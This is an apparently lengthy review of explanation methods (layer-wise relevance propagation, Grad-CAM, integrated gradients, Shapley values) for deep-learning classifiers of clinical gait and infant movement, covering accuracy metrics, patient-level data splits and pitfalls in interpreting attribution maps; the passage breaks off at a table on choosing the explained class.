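# Attribution maps for clinical movement classifiers: what they show about right and wrong predictions, and whether they justify trust

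## Movement classifiers, attribution maps and the four kinds of outcome

A movement classifier is a computer model that assigns a recording of a person's movement to a clinical category, such as healthy or Parkinson's disease. Clinicians already make this kind of judgement by eye. A neurologist watches a patient walk, and a trained assessor watches a video of a baby lying on its back and looks for "fidgety" movements, the small continuous movements that healthy infants make between about nine and twenty weeks of age. Their absence is an early warning of cerebral palsy. In *Automated identification of abnormal infant movements from smart phone videos*, Passmore, Kwong and colleagues (2024) say they automated this assessment because many hospitals have no trained assessor.

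Most recent movement classifiers are deep neural networks. Training adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model classified one patient as healthy and another as impaired. Researchers therefore often add an attribution map, a set of scores, usually drawn as colours, that show how much each joint, sensor channel or moment contributed to the output. Would differences between the maps of correctly classified and misclassified patients reveal what the model relies on? If so, would that justify a clinician's trust? The second question matters because developers intend these classifiers for clinical decision support, in which software informs a clinician's decision about a patient but does not make it alone.

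### From patient to prediction

The most precise recordings come from motion-capture laboratories. Filtjens, Ginis and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling and identification of characteristic kinematic features preceding freezing of gait*, used data from people wearing 34 reflective markers, which eight cameras tracked 100 times a second. Software turns the marker positions into joint angles. Force plates in the floor measure the ground reaction force, which is the force between foot and floor during a step. Pressure-sensing insoles measure much the same thing outside the laboratory, and other wearable devices carry accelerometers and gyroscopes. Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, a review of 31 studies, list problems with these methods, including signal drift and calibration errors in wearables and poor tracking of the pelvis in markerless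 camera systems.

Ordinary video is the cheapest source of movement data. A first network finds the joints in every frame, turning the patient into a moving stick figure. In the infant videos of Passmore and colleagues, which parents filmed at home on their phones, this automatic labelling was off by 3.7% of the infant's length on average, about the same as the disagreement between two human annotators. But the software placed the left heel with confidence in only 69% of frames, and clothes that covered the hands and feet made the labelling worse. The classifier's input is therefore already an estimate, and a map that highlights the heel may reflect a tracking problem.

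Movement classifiers differ in the input they use. *Use of Computer Vision with Conventional Video Recordings of Gait* (2026), a review of 46 studies, counted 29 that relied mainly on explicit measures such as step length or joint angles, nine that used raw joint coordinates and eight that combined the two. The input limits what an attribution map can show. If the input is average step length, for example, the map can't pick out a moment within the step.

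*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The baby lies on a mattress under a fixed camera for about five minutes. A tracker locates 19 body points in each frame, and the program cuts the sequence into five-second windows. Seventy networks (ten designs in seven trained versions each) then estimate the risk of cerebral palsy from each window, from 0 to 100%. The window's risk is the median of the seventy estimates, and the baby's risk is the median over all windows. If the baby's risk exceeds a fixed threshold, the output is "cerebral palsy". A colour from green to red shows how closely the seventy networks agree.

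Walking studies usually divide recordings by stride instead. Filtjens and colleagues stretched or squeezed every stride to 101 points, one for each percent from 0 to 100, and recorded a hip, a knee and an ankle angle at each point, which gives 303 numbers per stride. The network takes these numbers, and its last layer outputs one score per class. The softmax function then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. People tend to read these rescaled scores as probabilities, but predictions with a score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

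The methods for pooling outputs into one prediction per patient also differ. Chu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning-based silhouette gait detection framework for fall risk classification*, cut walking videos into two-second clips and took a majority vote over each person's clips. An attribution map typically explains the output for one stride or window, while the prediction for the patient comes from a median or a vote over dozens of them, so a single alarming window can have a vivid map and almost no influence on that prediction.

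### Counting right and wrong

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 100 people, 40 of whom have Parkinson's disease. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Output: Parkinson's | Output: healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Has Parkinson's (40) | 32 true positives | 8 false negatives |
| Healthy (60) | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives |

"Positive" means the model flagged the disease, and "true" means the flag or the all-clear was correct. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all people whom it classifies correctly, here 86 of 100, or 86%.

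A clinician who has a result needs to read the table by column. Of the 38 people flagged, 32 are ill, so the positive predictive value is 84%. Of the 62 cleared, 54 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 87%. Both values depend heavily on how common the disease is. In a group of 1,000 people of whom only 20 are ill, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 16 ill people and 98 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value drops to 14%.

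Passmore and colleagues report a sensitivity of 76%, a specificity of 65% and a positive predictive value of 28% for their classifier, so nearly three out of four positive predictions were wrong. The negative predictive value was 94%, only about 10 percentage points higher than the share of videos that showed normal movements (about 84%).

All these figures change with the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2, the patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The infant classifier with the 28% predictive value had an AUROC of 0.80, which shows that a clinician can infer little about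 one figure from the other.

The raw counts matter more than the percentages when comparing maps across the four outcomes. Groos and colleagues tested their system on 139 infants: 15 true positives, 7 false positives, 111 true negatives and 6 false negatives. This test set is large for the field but contains only 13 errors. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 48% to 89%. A difference between the maps of the six missed infants and those of the fifteen detected ones could easily be due to chance. The system classified two of the six missed infants as certain to be free of cerebral palsy, so not all the errors were borderline cases that a doctor might have caught from the colour code.

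The studies also differ in what they count as an error. Groos and colleagues compare predictions with a paediatrician's later diagnosis. Passmore and colleagues compare them with trained assessors' opinions of the same video, so some of the model's apparent errors may be the assessors' mistakes. Filtjens and colleagues report that 86.8% of strides were classified correctly. A false positive in their study is a single stride, and one patient can contribute several.

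### Why patients must not straddle the split

Developers measure performance on test data that they kept out of training. This separation is easy to get wrong with movement recordings, because one person supplies many strides or windows. If a program shuffles all strides before dividing them, strides from the same person end up in both the training and test sets.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people to explain how shuffling recordings can inflate accuracy. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to disease in this group, so a model tested on a person it has no data for would be right about half the time. But if each person is recorded ten times and the recordings are shuffled before being split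 into training and test sets, a test recording at 0.4 metres per second matches nine training recordings at the same speed, all labelled "healthy". Accuracy reaches 100% only because the model recognises the person.

Neural networks can easily recognise people from their gait. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell 57 healthy people apart, and one identified the right person from ground reaction forces 99.1% of the time. A clinical classifier could therefore use identity as a shortcut when the same person's records appear in both the training and test data. In smartphone data on everyday activities, Saeb and colleagues found an error of about 2% when they split the data by record. When they split it by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with thirty.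 They also reviewed 62 published studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearables. The median error was 5.6% in the 28 studies that split by record and 13.0% in those that split by person.

The field has not entirely stopped putting gait cycles from the same people in both training and test data. Krasteva, Stoyanov and Jekova (2026) did so in *MobileNetV2 for Multiclass Neurodegenerative Gait Analysis Using Bilateral Ground Reaction Force Images*, where they report 96.4% accuracy in telling apart three neurological diseases and healthy walking. They say that a test on unseen people is still necessary. *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (2026) analyses the same public database, which after quality control contains 13,440 stride cycles but only 63 people, and the number of people is the relevant sample size for a diagnostic tool.

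Splitting the data by person lowers accuracy by varying amounts. With pressure insoles, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals*, reported accuracies of 96.7% for single gait cycles, 93.4% for whole recordings and 84.8% for people who were not in the training data, although they did not use the same classifier throughout. On the same Parkinson's database, Choi, Jo and Jeong (2026), in *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease*, split by patient and still reached an average AUROC of at least 0.93 with three different networks. The models therefore detect a real signal, but shuffled splits overstate their accuracy. Headline averages also call for some caution. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2026), in *Current Trends in AI Gait Analysis*, pooled twelve studies of this database and found an accuracy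 of 96.4%, but rated the evidence for that figure as very low in quality.

Splitting data by patient does not show that a model works in another hospital. The 139 test infants in Groos and colleagues' study were a random quarter of the cohorts that supplied the training data, although the paper calls them an external validation sample. *GaitScreen* (2026), a force-plate classifier for orthopaedic patients, was also trained and tested on different people from a single dataset, and has not yet been tested on recordings from other laboratories.

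The split between training and test data affects the maps as well as the accuracy. If a network has learned to recognise individual patients, the map of a correct prediction may highlight features that identify the patient, and a reader will mistake them for signs of disease.

### What a map looks like, and what it is worth

An attribution map for one stride can be drawn as a coloured curve, with 0 to 100% of the stride on the horizontal axis and the bend of the knee on the vertical axis. The curve has a small hump soon after the heel lands and a much larger one when the leg swings forward. Red stretches have positive relevance, meaning that those values raised the score of the explained class, the class whose score the map breaks down. Blue stretches have negative relevance, meaning that those values lowered it. Filtjens and colleagues drew curves of this kind for strides just before freezing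 of gait, the brief episodes in which a person with Parkinson's disease cannot step forward despite trying. The colours show only where in the stride the evidence lay. If the top of the large hump is red and lower than usual, a clinician will probably conclude that the network responded to a stiff knee, but the stiffness is the clinician's interpretation.

For a wrong prediction, researchers also have to choose which class the map explains. If a network labels a patient with Parkinson's as healthy, the map can break down either the "healthy" score or the lower "Parkinson's" score. The two maps can look quite different for the same stride. Horst and colleagues always explained the true class. A comparison that uses the true class for some patients and the predicted class for others may find differences that come from this choice.

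An attribution map is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training for a model that people can't read directly. Choi and colleagues, for instance, trained their networks and then applied an attribution method called Integrated Gradients. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. An example is a short decision tree that refers anyone who walks below a certain speed with uneven steps. Li and colleagues built a similar model alongside their other classifiers, using rules with explicit value ranges for features of the pressure signal. An interpretable model can still be wrong about a patient, but it doesn't rely on a second procedure that could explain its calculation incorrectly.

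A post-hoc attribution map can be plausible without being faithful, so the two qualities need to be judged separately. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what clinicians expect, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. If a network separates patients from controls by walking speed but the map highlights the knee, a neurologist would find the map sensible and be misled. Another map might assign all its relevance to a glitch in one insole sensor. That map would look absurd, but if it were faithful, it would be useful because it would show that the classifier relies on a sensor fault.

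A clinician can check plausibility in a few minutes. Checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model, which are rare. Of the 31 gait studies that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, one measured faithfulness.

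## How an attribution map is computed from a movement recording

Attribution methods can give different maps for the same network and the same stride, because they measure different things. A model with three inputs is enough to show this. Suppose it scores a walk for Parkinson's disease from the forward lean of the trunk (a), the strength of the ankle's push-off (b) and the unevenness of the step times (c), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula, which is invented, is

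f = 2a − b + 0.5c

A strong push-off is therefore evidence against the disease. For a patient with a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and c = 0.8, the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2.

The three terms of that sum are already an attribution: 1.2 for lean, −0.4 for push-off and 0.4 for unevenness. They compare the patient with a baseline (a reference input) in which all three measurements are zero. A clinician might prefer to compare the patient with an average healthy walker, who has a = 0.5, b = 0.4, c = 0.2 and a score of 0.7. Each contribution is then the coefficient times the difference between patient and baseline, which gives 0.2 for lean, 0 for push-off and 0.3 for unevenness. Unevenness now ranks above lean, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Both attributions are correct, but the first breaks down the patient's whole score of 1.2, while the second breaks down the 0.5 by which that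 score exceeds the average healthy walker's.

The gradient, the change in the score per unit change in each input, is (2, −1, 0.5) for every patient. Push-off ranks second by absolute value, even for this patient, whose push-off is exactly average.

### Plain gradients

A deep network has no fixed coefficient for each input. The freezing-of-gait network of Filtjens and colleagues takes 303 numbers per stride, and a larger knee angle at 70% of the stride might raise the score for one patient and do nothing for another. In the formulas below, x is the list of inputs, xᵢ is one of them (such as the knee angle) and f(x) is the score of the explained class, usually before the softmax function. Alharthi, Al Ayidh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion*, for example, removed the softmax layer and picked one class before computing their maps.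 After the softmax, a class's score also rises when the evidence for other classes weakens.

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs are held fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all 303 gradients, giving the map a value for each joint at each percent of the stride. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a common version that squares each gradient. The squares add up to the squared length of the gradient rather than to the score, and squaring discards the direction of each effect. Such a map shows what would make the stride look more or less like Parkinson's disease, but not why the network gave it that score.

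Gradients also vanish where the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map gives no credit to x, even though it is the only input. If a gait network's score stops rising once a knee is stiff enough, the map will likewise give little credit to the stiffest knees.

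Multiplying each gradient by its input value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, includes the patient's own measurements in the attribution. Montavon and colleagues show that these products add up exactly to the score in networks of ReLU units (neurons that pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero) if the units have no bias, a constant added to each neuron's sum. Most networks have biases, so the total usually differs from the score.

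### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a fixed quantity and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. The program first runs the network forwards and stores the activation of every neuron. It sets the relevance of the output neuron for the explained class to the score f(x), and then divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it:

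Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = xᵢ · wᵢⱼ

Here j is a neuron in the upper layer and Rⱼ is its relevance, which the program has already computed. Neuron i is in the layer below, xᵢ is its activation (or the input value, if i is in the input layer), and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j. The product zᵢⱼ is i's contribution to j, and the sum over k covers everything that feeds j. A neuron that contributed 30% of j's total input receives 30% of j's relevance.

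No relevance is added or lost on the way down, so the map adds up to the score. Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the score meet this condition, including useless ones. The score of 1.2 in the example could be divided in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign, as 0.72, 0.24 and 0.24. These values add up to 1.2, but they wrongly show push-off as evidence for the disease.

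The basic formula breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 at that neuron turns into 100 and −99 one layer down. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the two values shrink to 50 and −49.5, which add up to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance. Biases absorb some too. Filtjens and colleagues used this rule. *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues, 2020) also used it to explain classifiers of ground reaction forces from 132 patients with hip, knee or ankle disorders and 62 healthy people. Its ε of 0.00001 absorbs very little unless contributions almost cancel.

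The alpha-beta rule prevents the blow-up by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of the contributions. The numbers α and β set their weights, with β at least 0 and α − β = 1, so that the total stays the same. (Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, which reverses the sign of β.) With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions receive relevance. Treating the three-input model as a single neuron shows how much the choice of rule matters:

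| Rule | Lean | Push-off | Unevenness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.3 | 0.96 | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The patient's push-off lowers the score by 0.4. One version of the alpha-beta rule does not show this effect and the other triples it, even though the attributions add up to the correct total in both.

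In deep networks, dropping the negative contributions can also make a map depend very little on which class it explains. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) used the α = 1, β = 0 rule to explain both the "Persian cat" score and the "King Charles spaniel" score of one photograph, and the two maps were almost identical. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers, and a long chain of such multiplications pushes any starting values towards the same pattern. In the worst case, the last layer, which distinguishes the classes, affects only the overall strength of the map. The maps of the predicted and the true class could then look the same for a misclassified patient. Most gait networks have far fewer layers, so the effect may be milder, and a developer can check for it by drawing both maps.

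Researchers have not agreed on which LRP rule to use for gait. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the epsilon rule has worked well for text, and that the alpha-beta rule and a related rule have worked well for the convolutional layers of image networks, which slide small filters over the input. Gait networks often slide such filters along curves, so neither result applies directly. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that developers can also use a different rule in each layer, so a paper that states only that it used LRP does not fully specify how its map was computed.

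Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every possible input can still get different LRP maps, because the method depends on each network's internal structure. Two training runs could therefore produce classifiers that make the same predictions for every patient but have different maps.

LRP gives each input a value, and these values can be added up over time to give a total for one joint, such as the knee, or over joints to give a total for one moment in the stride. Positive and negative values may cancel in these totals. Further processing can mean that the values no longer add up in this way. Alharthi and colleagues divided their relevance patterns by their maximum values, averaged them, smoothed the result three times and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Each smoothing step replaced a point's value with half of that value plus a quarter of each neighbour's.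 After three passes, a spike at a single time point keeps 31% of its height and spreads over three points on either side. Dividing by the maximum also makes the map for a barely positive score look as vivid as the map for a very high one, which makes it much harder to compare confident predictions with doubtful ones.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) doesn't go back to the inputs at all. It reads the last convolutional layer, where each filter has an activation at every position, and a position can be a moment, a joint or a joint at a moment. In a network suited to CAM, the program averages each filter's activations over all positions and then computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. CAM applies the same weights before the averaging:

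M(p) = Σₙ wₙ · Fₙ(p)

M(p) is the map's value at position p, Fₙ(p) is the activation of filter n at that position, and wₙ is the weight of filter n for the class being explained. The average of M over all positions equals that class's score minus the bias.

Many networks don't end in an average and a single weighted sum. Grad-CAM extends the idea to them by replacing wₙ with the average gradient of the score with respect to the filter's activations:

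gₙ = (1/P) · Σₚ ∂f/∂Fₙ(p)

Grad-CAM computes the map as M(p) = Σₙ gₙ · Fₙ(p), where Fₙ(p) is the value of feature map n at position p, and gₙ is the gradient of the class score with respect to Fₙ, averaged over all P positions. The usual version sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class being explained. The values in a Grad-CAM map don't generally add up to the class score.

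Both maps are coarse in time. The convolutional network of Slijepcevic and colleagues receives six force curves of 101 points each, joined end to end into 606 inputs, and its last convolutional layer has 48 positions. A Grad-CAM map for this network would have one value for every 12 inputs or so, which is about an eighth of the time the foot spends on the floor. Each value would depend on 42 neighbouring inputs, which near a join would include the end of one force curve and the start of the next. Software normally stretches such a map smoothly to the length of the recording, which makes it look more precise than it is.

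The network treats the skeleton as a graph, with joints as points and bones as the links between them. A graph convolution mixes each joint's signal with those of its neighbours. After a few layers, the activation at the knee also contains information from the hip and ankle, so the map may highlight the knee because of signals from either of them.

Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, applied both methods to the cerebral palsy system of Groos and colleagues. This gives each of the 19 body points one score per five-second window, drawn in green, yellow, orange or red. The score does not show when within the five seconds the infant made the decisive movement, or whether the networks responded to the point's position, its velocity or its distance from neighbouring points, all of which they receive as inputs.

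Pellano and colleagues took the median of the seventy networks' scores for each body point. This median can lose what the individual maps show. Suppose three networks each output 1, one only because of the wrist, one only because of the knee and one only because of the ankle. The median output is 1, but at least two of the three networks score zero at every joint, so the median map is zero everywhere.

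### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Choi and colleagues applied to their Parkinson's networks, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients along a whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline x′ and move in a straight line to the patient's recording x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

The variable t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's recording. An input's contribution is its difference from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient along the path. For the levelled-off score above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is therefore 0.5, and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full rise in the score. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points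 along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral.

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's. The map has the same resolution as the input, and two networks that give the same output for every input get the same maps. The map does not show how inputs interact, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge.

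A straight line is only one possible path, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explores others. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves new versions from other sets of conditions. None of these proofs determines which baseline to use, and changing the baseline alone changed the top-ranked input in the three-input model.

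For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, because it contains no objects and the network gives it a score near zero. Gait recordings have no equivalent. Filtjens and colleagues rescaled their joint angles to run from −1 to 1, so an all-zero stride would be one in which the hip, knee and ankle stay half bent throughout. With raw joint coordinates, an all-zero input puts the head, hands and feet at the same point. The networks were not trained on such inputs, so their scores for them, or for the half-collapsed bodies along the path from the baseline to the recording, may be arbitrary.

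An average healthy stride is a more natural baseline, but averaging can flatten the peaks of the movement curve. If one person's knee bends furthest at 70% of the stride and another's at 76%, the average curve has a lower and broader peak than either, so a patient with a normal knee may seem to bend it too far. Using many real healthy strides as baselines and averaging the resulting maps avoids this. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the contributions then add up to the patient's score minus the baselines' mean score.

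With a healthy baseline, the map also fails to show normal findings. The patient in the example has an average push-off, which gets a contribution of exactly zero, although a weaker push-off would have raised the score. This matters most for patients whom the model wrongly classifies as healthy. If such a patient walks almost normally, the map will be nearly blank, even though the normal-looking gait may be the reason for the error.

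Bach and colleagues suggest a third kind of reference, an input about which the classifier is most uncertain. A map computed against a borderline stride would show what moved the prediction toward one class. However, many different strides are borderline, so the developer must still choose among them.

Bach and colleagues point out that LRP needs no second recording, but an input of zero still receives no relevance under the epsilon or alpha-beta rule because it contributes nothing to the next layer. Sixt and colleagues note that the basic LRP rule gives the same map as gradient times input in a network of linear layers, ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several activations).

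This blind spot could affect real maps. Alharthi and colleagues trained networks to classify how fast healthy adults were walking. Slow walks take longer, so the researchers padded the shorter recordings with zeros, which makes the amount of padding a clue to speed. If the padding is still zero when it enters the network, an LRP map will leave it blank even when the network relies on it.

### Shapley values

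Shapley values come from economics, where they divide a joint cost or profit among the participants. For a movement classifier, the participants are the inputs. A program starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each switch. The change depends on which inputs it has already switched, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

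φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers all n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders of the inputs. B is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v(B) is the model's score when the inputs in B have the patient's values and the rest have the baseline's. As with integrated gradients, the contributions add up to the patient's score minus the baseline's.

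Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for a linear model but differ when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 at the baseline and 1 and 3 for the patient. Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the input with the value 1, because only that input limits the score along the path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute half the score to each input, because the score rises only once both inputs have changed to the patient's values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

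For gait, the two inputs in the example could be the strengths of the left and right legs. If these are almost equal, a tiny change in one can move all of the integrated-gradients credit from the left leg to the right, while the Shapley values stay at about half each.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a raw recording, because the number of combinations of 303 inputs has 92 digits. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a set of methods by Lundberg and Lee, approximates these values. An analyst can also reduce the number of combinations by grouping the inputs. Three joints make only eight combinations, and three joints in ten phases of the stride make about a billion. The analyst chooses the resolution, and a coarser grouping discards the differences within each group. *Explainable multimodal feature fusion networks for Parkinson's disease prediction* (Ravichandran, Murugan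 and colleagues, 2026) combines speech, handwriting and gait, and uses explanations to compare the contributions of these three sources and of the features extracted from them. This comparison is useful for deciding which test to keep, but it doesn't show which moment in a stride influenced the prediction.

A partly switched stride might also combine the patient's knee movement with a healthy person's hip and ankle movement, or have a knee angle that jumps for one-hundredth of the stride and then jumps back. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar combinations produce artefacts in the attributions.

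### Joints that move together

The hybrids are unrealistic because body parts move together. When a hip swings forward, the knee and foot move with it, and in most healthy people the left leg repeats what the right leg did half a stride earlier. This coordination complicates every method described here, even those that use no hybrids.

If two inputs, u and v, are equal in every patient, such as the same angle measured by two sensors, then the models 2u, 2v, u + v and 3u − v always give the same output. For a patient with u = v = 0.6, each model's score is 1.2, but the contributions of u and v against a zero baseline are (1.2, 0), (0, 1.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (1.8, −0.6). Which model training produces can depend on chance. Each map may be faithful to its own model, yet a clinician would read the maps as four different findings, including one in which v counts against the disease. In real gait,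 inputs are imperfectly correlated and so not fully interchangeable, but low attribution for a joint is still weak evidence that the joint is normal or uninformative.

To test how much of their force data was redundant, Slijepcevic and colleagues replaced both horizontal forces under both feet, two-thirds of all the inputs, with zeros and retrained the classifiers. Mean accuracy changed by between −5.0 and +1.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. But accuracy fell in 21 of 24 comparisons, which suggests that the horizontal forces add a little information. The vertical force can therefore largely replace the horizontal forces when classifiers are retrained without them. The original classifiers may still have used the horizontal forces, since the maps gave those forces considerable relevance when all the forces were on the same scale.

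Correlation also makes symmetrical maps harder to interpret. When Horst and colleagues trained networks to recognise people by their gait, relevance tended to fall on the same variables on the left and right sides of the body. They took this as a sign that symmetry between the sides matters. It may, but a network that never compares the sides could produce the same pattern by spreading its weight over two similar signals.

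### Rescaling the inputs

Developers rescale their data before training so that large numbers don't drown out small ones. This looks like housekeeping, but it changes the map. If a program rescales the three measurements in the opening example from 0–1 to the range from −1 to 1, the patient's values become 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6. With adjusted coefficients and a constant, the model gives the same output as before for every patient:

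f = a − 0.5b + 0.25c + 0.75

Against a zero baseline, the contributions are now 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15. Push-off now counts as evidence for the disease instead of against it, because zero now represents a moderate push-off, stronger than the patient's, rather than no push-off. The gradients have also halved.

Retraining the network on rescaled data also changes the model. In the data of Slijepcevic and colleagues, the vertical force is much larger than the horizontal ones. Without rescaling, almost all the relevance was in the vertical force. When each force was rescaled to between −1 and 1, large parts of the horizontal forces became relevant too, but accuracy did not change significantly. Slijepcevic and colleagues recommend rescaling because they consider maps that ignore the horizontal forces clinically unreasonable. Their argument rests on plausibility, since the accuracies give no reason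 to prefer either set of classifiers.

Some of the new relevance may arise because rescaling moves the zero point of the inputs. After rescaling, two of the three types of classifier that Slijepcevic and colleagues used had their highest relevance in the vertical force during the first and last 5% of the foot's contact with the floor. The researchers suggest unsteady balance and measurement noise as possible reasons, but the epsilon rule may also contribute. It gives almost no relevance to values close to zero, and the force is close to zero when the foot lands or leaves. Rescaling turns the smallest force into −1, which is as far from zero as an input can be, so the rule can then give it more relevance. The third type, a convolutional network, had its highest relevance at the force peaks. For its first layer, the researchers had used a different rule, which spreads relevance evenly regardless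 of the input values.

### Range, speed or timing

A red patch on the knee curve at 70% of the stride may mean that the knee bends too little, bends too slowly or reaches its peak too late. Horst and colleagues found this ambiguity in their own maps. For two participants, the highest relevance was in the vertical force at about the same moment, roughly 10% into the foot's contact with the floor, yet the network easily distinguished the two. The size or shape of the force at that moment must have differed, but the location of the colour doesn't show how.

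The colours on an attribution map can be misleading. Suppose a filter subtracts each knee angle from the next one, so that it responds only to speed. If the angle goes from 40 to 45 degrees, the filter's output is 5. Basic LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both assign −40 to the earlier angle and +45 to the later one. The map then has a deep blue point next to a deep red one, and a reader might conclude that the exact posture at each moment was important. If a marker sits slightly differently on the leg and adds 10 degrees to every angle, the output is still 5, but the map changes to −50 and +55. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP gives all the relevance to the later angle and none to the earlier one, so the map doesn't show that the filter compares the two.

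Data preparation can rule out some interpretations of a map. Stretching every stride to 101 points removes its duration, so the network can't respond directly to a slow stride, although slow walking also changes the shape of the curves. Horst and colleagues standardised each joint-angle curve within each recording, giving it a mean of zero and a fixed spread. This removes the difference between a knee that moves through 40 degrees and one that moves through 60 in the same pattern. A clinician therefore can't infer a reduced range of motion from a red knee on such a map, because the network never received that information.

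Developers can also transform the input so that the map shows the property they are interested in. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a Parkinson's classifier that first splits wearable sensor signals into frequencies. Its Grad-CAM maps show which frequencies and body locations contributed, so they can distinguish a fast tremor from a slow sway. A map of the raw signal would show either one only as a highlighted stretch of time.

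## Case studies comparing correctly and wrongly classified patients

Researchers who compare the maps of correctly and wrongly classified patients must choose which class each map explains, whether it represents one patient or many, and which patients to show. They must also trust the diagnosis used to judge whether each prediction is right. Published studies differ on all of these points, and the differences can change what a comparison seems to show.

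### Which class the map explains

There are three ways to choose the explained class:

| Outcome | Always the disease class | The predicted class | The true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | disease | disease | disease |
| False negative | disease | healthy | disease |
| False positive | disease | disease | healthy |
| True negative | disease | healthy | healthy |

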